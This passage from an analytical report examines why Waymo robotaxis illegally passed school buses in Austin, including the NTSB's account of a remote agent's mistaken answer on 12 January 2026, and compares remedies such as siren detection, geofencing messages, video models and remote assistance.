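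By this account, the software had treated a loading bus as if it were waiting to pull out. Yet the car was already yielding to the bus, which suggests that it had recognised the signals. Waymo's remedy was to change the priorities, so that staying still for flashing lights or an extended stop arm now outweighs getting out of the way. That rule works only if the planner receives the state of the lights or the arm, which also suggests that the car could recognise them. Waymo did not describe a better bus detector or a corrected prediction. The fault in the recall was therefore mainly in planning, set off by a wrong prediction, and was not perceptual aliasing.

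That explanation does not cover every case. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, which leaves at least seven of Austin's 19 without a published cause. The Austin cases began in the first week of school in August, before the faulty release was in wide use, and Atlanta's count goes back to May. Some of the cars also passed without stopping first, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

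Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the Austin district's transport, described the problem differently in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, saying that the cars treated a school bus "like a stop sign". The comparison may be literal, because a stop arm is a hinged stop sign. At a junction, a driver stops at the sign and goes when the way is clear. If a detector gave the stop arm and the junction sign the same label, the car would do the same beside a bus. That would be aliasing in the representation, but a bystander couldn't distinguish it from the planning fault in the recall. No published evidence shows that Waymo's software makes this mistake.

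A car could also stop for a school bus and then start again because it fails to retain what it has just detected. A flashing light is dark for part of every cycle, and a passing lorry can hide a stop arm for a second or two. A car that has stopped for active signals should stay stopped until it has evidence that they have been switched off, and a moment without detecting them is not enough. Waymo may have had similar trouble elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports a recall that followed a collision in which a Waymo was obeying a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

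Investigators could use the vehicles' logs to tell these explanations apart. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident, synchronised with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. It also asked how the software detects and classifies stopped buses, and what part remote assistance plays. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA appears to have published the answers.

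### Passings after the update

Waymo had received 20 citations in Austin by 1 December. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists further passings on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026) reports that on 19 December a Waymo slowed but did not fully stop while an adult and a child were crossing in front of it. Children were visible in seven of the first 22 videos.

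The NTSB has since identified another passing of a stopped school bus, on 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports one on 25 March. These bring the publicly reported total for Austin to 26. Atlanta's schools had counted nine by the end of January. Nobody has reported a collision or an injury in any of these cases.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, quotes NHTSA's statement that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025.

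The public counts cannot add up to that majority. Austin recorded 19 passings before the update was complete, and seven more became known afterwards. Even if all nine of Atlanta's had come after the update, which the September video rules out, the later total would be only 16. NHTSA must therefore have counted many incidents that neither district has made public, or left out many of Austin's early ones. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA's filing lists eight citations from Austin, but Waymo's own reports and the overall total are confidential.

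The update may have made each encounter with a stopped bus safer, even though most of the passings came after it. The faulty release was in general use for only about two months, and the period after the update is much longer. Waymo's weekly mileage also roughly doubled between October 2025 and February 2026, when Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put it at over four million.

Austin's figures may show a slow improvement. The district counted about 1.5 passings a week before the update meant to fix the problem, and a total of about six in the eight weeks after it, which included the winter holidays. The public record shows only one more in the ten weeks from mid-January to late March. If that record is complete, the sharpest drop came about two months after the update.

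Waymo says it has received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Schools were closed for part of that time, and a passing rarely leads to a citation unless the bus has a camera. But the period also includes the first weeks of the new school year, and Austin recorded most of its 19 passings in the first weeks of the previous one. Receiving no citations over nearly the same weeks would be good evidence of a real change if Waymo's cars still meet Austin's buses about as often. It would not show which software change was responsible.

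Both federal inquiries remain open. NHTSA's query can lead the agency to demand a new or wider recall. The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January 2026 and expected to need 12 to 14 months, so its findings may arrive in early 2027. Lung and Carlson (2026) point out in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that the NTSB has no enforcement power, but companies usually adopt its recommendations.

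### The incident of 12 January 2026

The best-documented passing took place two months after the update. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather and daylight, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction, with no barrier between opposing traffic.

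An empty Waymo, approaching from the opposite direction in the left lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus then passed it in the next lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed on the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind it followed. In all, the Waymo and five non-Waymo vehicles passed the bus.

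The software still distinguished the two situations when it sent its query. It requested exactly the information it lacked, the type of vehicle and the state of its signals, and the car stayed where it was until the answer arrived. A person gave the wrong answer, and the car then acted as it would beside a bus waiting in traffic, although its cameras were still facing a bus with its stop arms out.

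It is unclear why the agent said no. The NTSB has not published the image or video the agent saw, or how long the agent had to answer. A still picture taken while the strobes were dark would show unlit lamps, though it should still show the stop arms. The three westbound cars could have briefly blocked the view as they drove between the Waymo and the bus. Colour blindness is an unlikely cause because Waymo tests its agents for it.

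The wording of the question may have contributed. It asks two things, so "No" can mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. An agent looking at the wrong vehicle would also answer "No". The answer also describes only one moment, and the bus driver can switch on the signals a second later. Separate questions about the bus, the lights and the arms would show where an agent had gone wrong and make contradictions between the answers and the car's camera images easier to detect.

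Other drivers' behaviour was also misleading here, though it can be useful evidence in other cases, such as when drivers pull over for an approaching ambulance. Four drivers had illegally passed the bus before the agent answered. Software or a person who inferred from this that the bus was not loading would have been wrong. The NTSB does not say whether either made that inference.

One agent's answer may not be enough. Suppose, using invented figures, the software puts the probability that the bus is loading at 90 per cent, and agents get such questions wrong once in 100 times. A "No" divides the odds by 99, from 9:1 in favour to 11:1 against. The bus is still loading with a probability of about 8 per cent, so the car should keep waiting if passing a loading bus is more than 11 times as bad as a needless wait. If a second agent independently gave the same answer, the odds would fall to 1,089:1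 against. Even a careful agent's mistake can easily do more harm than a few more seconds' wait.

Waymo describes its agents as advisers who do not drive the car. Senator Markey's office questioned seven driverless-car companies in 2026 and reports that all of them claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office rightly says that the Austin case casts doubt on this claim, because the car acted on advice that its own cameras could have contradicted. Better training on buses would help if the software did not recognise the stop arms, but if it recognised them and still followed the agent's answer, Waymo would have to change how much weight the software gives to an agent's reply.

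A trade press article, School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), treats the cause as settled, but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The agent certainly made an error, but that does not explain why the software needed to query the agent about a bus with strobing lights in clear daylight.

### What the fixes changed

The main change in the November update could not have prevented this passing on its own. The new priority rule requires the car to stay still for a school bus with active signals, but on 12 January the car did not know whether the signals were active, and the rule no longer applied once the agent said they were not. A fix for planning does not correct a fault in recognition, though it may make the fault easier to notice by removing the more common cause of the same behaviour. Waymo's filing also mentions "other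 enhancements" around school buses but does not describe them.

In early December, Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and the company tested two of its cars there for four hours. Waymo later said it had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" and was reviewing the results. That suggests its engineers suspected that the cars did not always recognise the lights. Bus makers arrange and time their lights differently, so a network could learn a distinction from seven buses that it would not learn from millions more miles behind ordinary traffic.

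Hafezizadeh complained that Waymo had two or three more violations after the test. But new data doesn't change a car's behaviour until engineers have retrained, tested and installed the software, and Waymo has not said when it did so. A parking lot also lacks the low sun, rain and passing cars that make lights hard to recognise on a street. Waymo has not published how much data it added, or how well its cars detected active signals before or after. The public record therefore shows that passings became rarer in Austin, but not that the cars got better at telling the two buses apart.

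While the cause was unknown, Waymo could have chosen an action that was tolerable in both situations. Its cars might have waited beside every stationary school bus until it moved, which would have blocked some lanes, or stayed away from bus routes at school hours, as the district asked. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stand down if there is proof that its software is breaking traffic law, and notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers back in the cars. The district's proposed hours add up to more than eight a day, so a pause would have been costly. It would also have taken away rides that are, judging by Waymo's crash record, safer than those with human drivers.

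### Whether Waymo outperforms human drivers around buses

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that the company was confident its safety around school buses was "superior to human drivers", according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. He also said its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. Waymo has published no comparison with human drivers to support the first claim. When reporters asked about buses, it cited its cars' twelvefold reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians, which is a different measure. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the filing doesn't include the figures.

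The claim could still be true. By mid-January the Austin district had issued more than 7,000 citations that school year, and 24 of them, or about one in 290, went to Waymo. Waymo's cars passed illegally less often than the average driver only if they made up more than one in 290 of the vehicles that met a loading bus. Robotaxis are a small part of Austin's traffic, so it isn't obvious whether they did.

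Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, instead compares Waymo with individual drivers. About 98 per cent of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, while Waymo received 24 citations. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because its fleet meets far more buses than any one person does. But every car in the fleet gets the same software, so Waymo can apply the lesson of one citation to all of them.

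In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo has not published that number. Anyone could check Peña's claim with it and an estimate of the same figure for other drivers.

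## Trials of remedies: sound, outside signals, context, doubt and human help

Fixing aliasing at the sensor takes another sensor or a message from outside the car, while better software may be enough to fix aliasing in the representation. Companies have described both kinds of remedy but have published few measurements of how well they work.

### Sirens

With microphones, a car can detect a siren even when a lorry or a bend hides the ambulance. The software usually turns the sound into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each pitch is over time. A siren appears as a line that rises and falls, which a neural network can learn to recognise.

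The direction comes from timing. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second and reaches the nearest microphone first. For two microphones a distance d apart, the delay in seconds is

τ = d cos θ / 343,

where θ is the angle between the line through the microphones and the direction of the siren. With microphones 1.5 metres apart, a siren directly in line with them gives a delay of 4.4 milliseconds, and one at 60 degrees gives 2.2.

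Locating a siren with only two microphones also creates aliasing. A siren 60 degrees to the left of the line through the microphones gives the same delay between them as one 60 degrees to the right, so the car needs a third microphone away from that line. Steady tones are also ambiguous because they repeat. A tone of 1,000 hertz repeats every millisecond, so a delay of 2.2 milliseconds looks the same as one of 1.2 milliseconds. The changing pitch of a siren removes most of that ambiguity.

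Echoes are harder to deal with. If a building hides an ambulance in a side street on the left, the loudest sound may be an echo from a wall on the right. The software can compare the sound's direction over several seconds, since an echo's direction often jumps as the car passes gaps between buildings, but this uses up some of the warning time.

The distance at which a car can detect a siren depends heavily on the street. Suppose a siren measures 120 decibels at 3 metres. In open air the level falls by 6 decibels with each doubling of distance, so at 300 metres it is 80 decibels, still above the noise of most traffic. A building in the way can reduce it by another 20 decibels or more, and traffic may then drown out the siren. An ambulance travelling 50 kilometres per hour faster than the car needs about 22 seconds to close a gap of 300 metres, but less than 4 seconds to close one of 50 metres.

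A single accuracy figure for siren detection can mislead. In an hour with no sirens, software that checks the sound every half-second makes 7,200 checks. If 99 per cent of them are correct, it still raises 72 false alarms. Requiring several detections in a row can reduce false alarms, but it delays the response to a real siren.

The companies' accounts contain little to compare with these calculations. Waymo says its cars can often register a siren before the cameras detect the vehicle, but it gives no distance or error rate. Djuric and Yang (2022), in *Capability spotlight*, wrote that Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries, was only "looking into" training its system on sirens. A siren detector also cannot help with a fire engine that has arrived and turned off its siren, or with the motion of one that is still moving. Cruise said its car had identified the siren of the fire engine it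 collided with in 2023.

### Messages from emergency services

A message from outside the car can resolve aliasing at the sensor because it doesn't depend on what the car's sensors can register. For example, a police dispatcher who closes a street knows about the closure before any car's camera has the street in view.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1 Article 3.7* defines an emergency geofencing message as one that directs driverless cars to leave or avoid an area because of an emergency. From 1 July 2026, a company that applies to test driverless cars must certify that, within two minutes of receiving such a message, it will direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. It must also answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, with staff who know the car's situation.

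The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not the cars' departure. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that any car already inside the zone must exit and that no more may enter. The adopted definition requires only that the company "issue direction". California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department adopted this wording after commenters objected that the draft went beyond the state's statute. A company can therefore send the instruction on time while one of its cars remains in the zone, unable to find a way out. The announcement does warn that a company may lose its permit or have it limited if its cars break the restriction.

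These deadlines suit a fire or a standoff that lasts for hours, but they are too slow for a sudden call. KSAT's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026) reports that in the Austin shooting of 1 March, a police officer moved the blocking Waymo within two minutes of arriving. If a dispatcher had sent a message when the officer arrived, California's deadline would not yet have passed when the officer moved the car. The ambulance was also on its way to the scene, and a closed area protects crews on the way only if officials draw it to include their route.

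Turning a message into a boundary can introduce errors too. Officials may identify the place by an address, a junction or coordinates. A junction has no edge, so someone has to decide how far the closed area extends. Cars can still stop among the fire hoses if the area is too small, and a larger area than necessary also keeps them off streets where they were causing no problems.

A car should not treat the lack of a message as proof that a street is clear. Suppose officials send messages for 30 per cent of emergency scenes, and the car estimates from its other evidence a 10 per cent probability of a scene ahead. If no message arrives, the probability falls only to about 7 per cent.

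*California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports a new rule that penalises companies when a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes. Waymo said the March blockage in Austin lasted less than three minutes. Such a fine may discourage companies from abandoning a broken-down car, but it gives them little reason to improve how their software recognises an ambulance.

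Texas requires less. *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, describes an authorisation that commercial operators have needed since 28 May 2026. Operators must state that their vehicles can obey traffic law, and must give the state's public safety department a plan for how emergency crews should deal with them. The list of duties does not include closed-area messages or a time limit for answering calls.

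TxDMV's guidance for police, *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), states that the department may act only if a vehicle's operation could result in serious bodily injury. That test would be hard to apply to a brief blockage that harmed no patient. Police can still enforce traffic law, but since 2017 Texas has barred cities from writing their own rules for driverless cars, according to KSAT.

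California also requires companies to certify that their systems are designed to detect and respond to an active emergency vehicle. The clause sets no minimum detection rate or distance, so a company with a weak detector could truthfully certify this.

### A second look at each object

When the camera images contain the difference between two situations, software can analyze an object again after detecting it. Buehler (2023), in *Technically Speaking*, describes such a system at Motional, the company behind nuScenes. Detectors find objects in three dimensions, and a tracker links them over time. The software then crops each tracked object from the last several camera frames and passes the crops to a second network. Separate outputs of that network indicate whether a vehicle has flashing lights, what shape it is, and whether a person is an authority figure directing traffic.

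In Buehler's main example, a vehicle comes up fast from behind. Lidar, radar and the ordinary classifier can determine that it is a car and how fast it is moving, but not whether it is a police car or "just an unsafe driver in a hurry". The second network detects the markings and the flashing blue lights, and the robotaxi pulls over. In another example, the system classifies a crossing guard as a person directing traffic instead of a pedestrian. Mistaking a guard for a pedestrian may have held up the row of Waymos in Austin.

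Using several frames matters for flashing lamps, which may be dark in any single frame. Buehler's illustration shows crops from seven consecutive frames. At ten frames a second, these would span 0.6 seconds, long enough to catch the lamp lit even if it goes dark for half a second at a time.

A crop leaves out the object's surroundings, and Ma and colleagues found that relabelling lidar detections from single crops lowered average scores on nuScenes. Motional's network keeps the first label and adds its answers to it, which may avoid some of that loss. But a police traffic break consists of several patrol cars spread across the lanes, and a crop of one car doesn't show the formation. The second network also can't examine an object that the first stage missed.

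Djuric and Yang describe a similar approach at Aurora, which trains its software on labelled camera data to associate rapid changes in the brightness and colour of a vehicle's lamps with emergency vehicles. The system then works out whether the emergency vehicle affects the lorry's path, takes any immediate action and alerts a remote assistant.

Neither company gives an accuracy figure, although emergency vehicles are common enough for accuracy to be measured. Djuric and Yang estimate that Texas has one emergency vehicle on the road for every 70 or so lane miles, assuming that a tenth of the state's roughly 10,000 are out at any time. They are off by a factor of ten, because 1,000 vehicles on 679,917 lane miles is one per 680. Even at that lower density, a 250-mile trip on a four-lane highway covers 1,000 lane miles and would pass one or two on average.

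Researchers have tested two other remedies that work on camera images. Combining separately trained camera and lidar detectors raised the detection score for emergency vehicles on the nuScenes dataset, and Caracetamol made detectors more confident about cars with flashing lights. Neither test measured whether the software could tell an emergency vehicle on a call from one with its lamps off.

### Staged and simulated scenes

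Aurora also stages the scenes it wants its software to learn. At test tracks in Pittsburgh and in East Liberty, Ohio, its drivers used police-issue vehicles to act out traffic stops, high-speed pursuits and crash scenes. Other drivers in lorries and cars fitted with Aurora's system demonstrated the right responses, such as slowing down or pulling over. Aurora turned the recordings into simulations and says it can generate thousands of variations of each scene.

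Developers can make up for the shortage of rare examples by staging them. A driver can repeat the same approach with the lamps on and off, which gives the network two recordings that differ in almost nothing else but need different actions. Ordinary driving rarely supplies such pairs. Developers can also hold back some pairs to test whether the planner's input differs between them.

A simulation can improve perception only if it includes sensor readings. Some simulators skip the cameras and give the planner a list of correctly labelled objects. These can teach a planner to pull over for an object labelled "active emergency vehicle", but they don't test whether the car's perception software will produce that label. Simulated camera images carry a different risk, because a network may learn how the simulated lamps look and fail to recognize the glare of a real one.

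The variations also start from situations that somebody thought of, so changing the weather and speed in a simulated traffic stop will not produce a flat hose across a street or a firefighter waving with a torch. Aurora's account contains no results, so it is unclear how much the staged scenes improved detection of emergency vehicles on the road.

### Models that watch video and describe it

The best recent measurements come from models that process several seconds of video. In *VLM-AutoDrive* (2026), Bhat, Huang and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA adapted vision-language models to sort dashcam clips into normal driving, near-collisions and collisions. They cut about 10,000 videos into about 53,000 clips of four to six seconds and kept 198 for testing, 66 of each kind.

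The published scores imply that, before the team trained it on these clips, a model called Cosmos-Reason1 labelled 187 of the 198 as normal driving, including 122 of the 132 that showed a collision or a near miss. It labelled no clip as a collision, although the video clearly showed the difference between the dangerous events and ordinary traffic.

Training on labelled clips, with captions and questions about each scene, raised its accuracy from 35 to 77 per cent. A second model, NVILA, rose from 39 to 86 per cent. These counts follow from the published scores:

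| Model after training | Collisions labelled correctly (of 66) | Dangerous clips labelled normal (of 132) | Normal clips labelled dangerous (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason1 | 36 | 19 | 4 |
| NVILA | 46 | 5 | 2 |

The mix of training examples made a large difference. The original data had about 43,000 normal clips, 9,000 near-collisions and 1,000 collisions. Training on that mix gave an F1 score of zero for collisions (F1 combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1). When the team repeated each collision clip 15 times and each near-collision clip twice, the score for collisions rose to 0.64 and overall accuracy rose from 57 to 76 per cent. Variety still mattered, as balanced sets with only 1,000 or 3,000 clips per class did much worse than the full balanced set of 68,000.

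Frame rate had an even larger effect on overall accuracy. The model was right 41 per cent of the time at one frame per second, 66 per cent at 15 and 76 per cent at 30. The F1 score for near-collisions rose from 0.03 to 0.76. Many of these events are visible for less than half a second, so a slow frame rate can miss them entirely, causing aliasing before the network processes anything.

Cosmos-Reason1 was right 77 per cent of the time when it answered directly, but 63 per cent when it first wrote out its reasoning. Bhat and colleagues attribute the drop to reasoning examples that were too few and too alike. A larger model didn't help either, since the 33-billion-parameter version of NVILA scored slightly below the 8-billion one.

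These scores probably overstate the models' accuracy. The team describes dividing overlapping clips individually between the training and test sets, so neighbouring clips from one video may have been in both. Normal driving is also far more common on the road than in the test. NVILA wrongly flagged 2 of 66 normal clips (3 per cent). At that rate, a car checking consecutive five-second clips of normal driving would raise about 22 false alarms an hour, although with so few test clips the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 75. The normal clips came from videos that also contained a collision or near miss, so they may be harder to classify than everyday traffic.

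The test did not cover emergency vehicles, police officers or school buses. A clip of a car driving calmly past a closed fire scene would count as normal driving. The models also classified finished clips, which is useful for finding rare events in recordings but comes too late for a car that has to avoid the collision. Bhat and colleagues say they can add new kinds of event, such as running a red light, but a developer first has to name the event and label examples of it. A vision-language model that describes a scene to a planner has a similar limitation, because it can describe the scene correctly without identifying the event. For example, "A police car is ahead in the next lane" is true of both a patrol and a traffic break.

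### Why novelty alarms stay silent

Some systems include an alarm for unfamiliar inputs, so that the car can slow down or request help when a scene is unlike its training data. The alarm works for things that are new to the network, such as a sofa on a motorway, but fails for merged situations because they look ordinary to the software.

The cause is feature collapse, in which a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features because the difference hardly affected its training error. Many novelty alarms measure how far an input's features are from those of the training examples. If a police car responding to a call has nearly the same features as a commuter's car, that distance is small and the alarm does not go off.

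A toy network with a single feature shows the effect. Let the feature be

f = L + 0.01R,

where L is the length of the vehicle in metres and R is 1 if a red lamp is lit and 0 if not. Suppose the cars in the training data have an average f of 4.7 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the alarm sounds at three standard deviations. A police car 4.9 metres long has an f of 4.90 with its lamp off and 4.91 with it lit. Both values are about 0.7 standard deviations from the average, so neither triggers the alarm. A stretched limousine of 6 metres is 4.3 standard deviations away and does trigger it, although the car can treat the limousine like any other.

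If the weight on the lamp were 2 instead of 0.01, the lit police car would have an f of 6.9 and would easily set off the alarm. But a network with that weight already preserves the distinction, so a classifier could use it directly.

Confidence scores have the same weakness, because a network can label a police car "car" with high confidence and be correct. Comparing several networks helps only if at least one of them distinguishes police cars from other cars.

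An alarm could bypass the collapsed features by working on the raw images, but it would then react to every odd paint job and advertisement. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of emergency vehicles and 1 per cent of all others. At the ratio in nuScenes, only about 11 per cent of its alarms would be for emergency vehicles. The alarm also could not detect a police car as new if thousands of training images already showed police cars labelled "car".

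The blind spot also affects how companies collect training data. Buehler describes how Motional searches for crops on which its second network is uncertain and has people label them. This finds borderline cases efficiently, but it misses a police officer whom the network confidently classifies as an ordinary pedestrian. A random sample would include some of these errors, as would a search based on a separate signal, such as checking what the camera software reported each time the microphones registered a siren.

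### The cost of yielding when in doubt

Yielding to any vehicle that might be an ambulance does not remove the aliasing, but it limits the harm if a needless stop has only minor consequences.

Near an emergency scene it may not be. Let N be the ordinary cost of a needless stop, q the probability that the stopped car gets in a crew's way, and D the cost of blocking a crew. The full cost of a needless stop is then N + qD. If M is again the loss from failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, stopping is better when

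p / (1 − p) > (N + qD) / M,

where p is the probability that the vehicle really is one to yield to.

If M and D are both 100N, the car should stop on an ordinary street, where perhaps one stop in 10,000 gets in a crew's way, when p is above about 1 per cent. A weak cue is enough to reach that threshold. On a street beside a shooting, q might be 1 in 4. The expected harm of a needless stop then rises from about N to 26N, and the car should stop only if p is above about 21 per cent. These figures are invented, but the threshold generally rises around emergency scenes, where doubt is most common and a stopped car does the most harm.

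*More robotaxi safety issues*, an Off the Kuff blog post that quotes a news report, states that driverless cars blocked traffic or ignored police directions in 25 per cent of the incidents in the City of Austin's database from July 2023 to June 2026. The entries are unverified and leave out the times when stopping was right, but they show that needless or badly placed stops are a large part of what people complain about.

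A better default depends on where the car is. Aurora says it aims to pull over without blocking junctions, which keeps most of the benefit of yielding and lowers q. A car in a junction might do better to creep to the far side before stopping. Both choices require the planner to identify the space a fire engine would need, and few public tests measure whether it can.

California may soon have better figures on how often a car's cautious stop obstructs other people. Its new rules require companies to report vehicle immobilisations, a term the California DMV limits to cars operating without a driver. The state could work out the figures if the reports give the place and cause of each immobilisation.

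### Help from a person at a distance

A remote assistant can recognise a police officer or a loading school bus that the software has misclassified. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is the broadest public account of how companies use such staff, and draws on answers from Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. None of the seven would say how often its staff help the cars, so outsiders cannot calculate how often that help is wrong.

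Half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas and need only a local driving licence. Waymo told a Senate hearing that it has staff in the Philippines. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, as well as give advice. No federal standard covers this work.

The office stresses the delay in the connection. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those overseas, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Research on remote driving suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be dangerous, but the office acknowledges that nobody has found the equivalent limit for remote advice.

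When a stopped car sends a question to a remote agent, the connection delay is probably a small part of the problem. The extra 100 milliseconds that Waymo's overseas link takes matters more for a moving car, which travels 1.3 metres in that time at 30 miles per hour. An agent who needs five seconds to interpret the scene adds 20 times as much delay as the overseas link. The agent who gave the wrong answer on 12 January was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain that error.

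A more serious worry is that one large emergency can prompt many cars to request help at once. If 40 cars question 10 agents at the same moment, and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last cars wait two minutes for an answer. California requires companies to describe how they determine the number of agents they need, but it sets no minimum.

The California DMV's rule, which applies to commercial services as well as tests, is stricter about training. Companies must train and certify each assistant for the type of request the assistant handles. Assistants must hold a valid driving licence, though the rule doesn't specify which country must have issued it. They must also be able to immobilise the car or move it as an emergency official directs. The rule doesn't limit the share of answers they may get wrong.

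Aliasing limits remote help in two ways. Nothing prompts a car to send a question when it has confidently misclassified a scene. When advice does arrive, the car can check it only against its own description of the scene. Zoox told the office that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", and Waymo said that its system can reject suggestions. If the description omits a school bus's stop arm, wrong advice to drive on will not conflict with it. A car that relies on its own description would also reject correct advice if an agent reported that a fire crew had closed a road the description showed as clear.

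A sensible rule would let a car accept any advice to stay still that doesn't create a new danger, but require stronger evidence, such as a second agent's answer, before it acts on advice to proceed. Near an ambulance's route, this would sometimes keep a car where it should not be, so an instruction from an officer at the scene would have to override the rule.

California's telephone and voice links help because they let the officer make contact first. The firefighters in Austin got the row of Waymos moving this way after hand signals had failed, though it took several minutes. In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, Markey (2026) accepts that it may be an important backup but warns that it can add new risks without proper oversight.

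### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | Kind of aliasing addressed | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siren detection | At the sensor, for vehicles with a siren on | Statements by Waymo and Aurora, without error rates | False alarms, and echoes that give the wrong direction |
| Closed-area messages | Both kinds, at fixed scenes | Rules from California DMV, without published results | Delay of minutes, and reliance on officials to send them |
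| Second-stage classifier | In the representation | Descriptions by Buehler and Djuric and Yang, without accuracy figures | Labels that developers must choose beforehand, and loss of the surroundings |
| Staged and simulated scenes | In the representation | Description by Djuric and Yang, without results | Track time, and coverage only of scenes that developers think of |
| Video and vision-language models | In the representation, especially for brief events | 77 and 86 per cent accuracy on 198 clips, from Bhat and colleagues; no test on emergency vehicles | False alarms in normal driving, and heavy computing |
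| Novelty alarms | Neither, once features have collapsed | Laboratory images that differ but have nearly the same features | Alarms for harmless oddities |
| Yielding when in doubt | Both, by limiting the harm | Incident reports from Austin, without a count of successful stops | Needless stops that can block crews |
| Remote assistance | Both, if the car or an official makes contact | Individual successes and errors; no company gave Office of Senator Edward J. Markey a rate | Waiting time and wrong answers |
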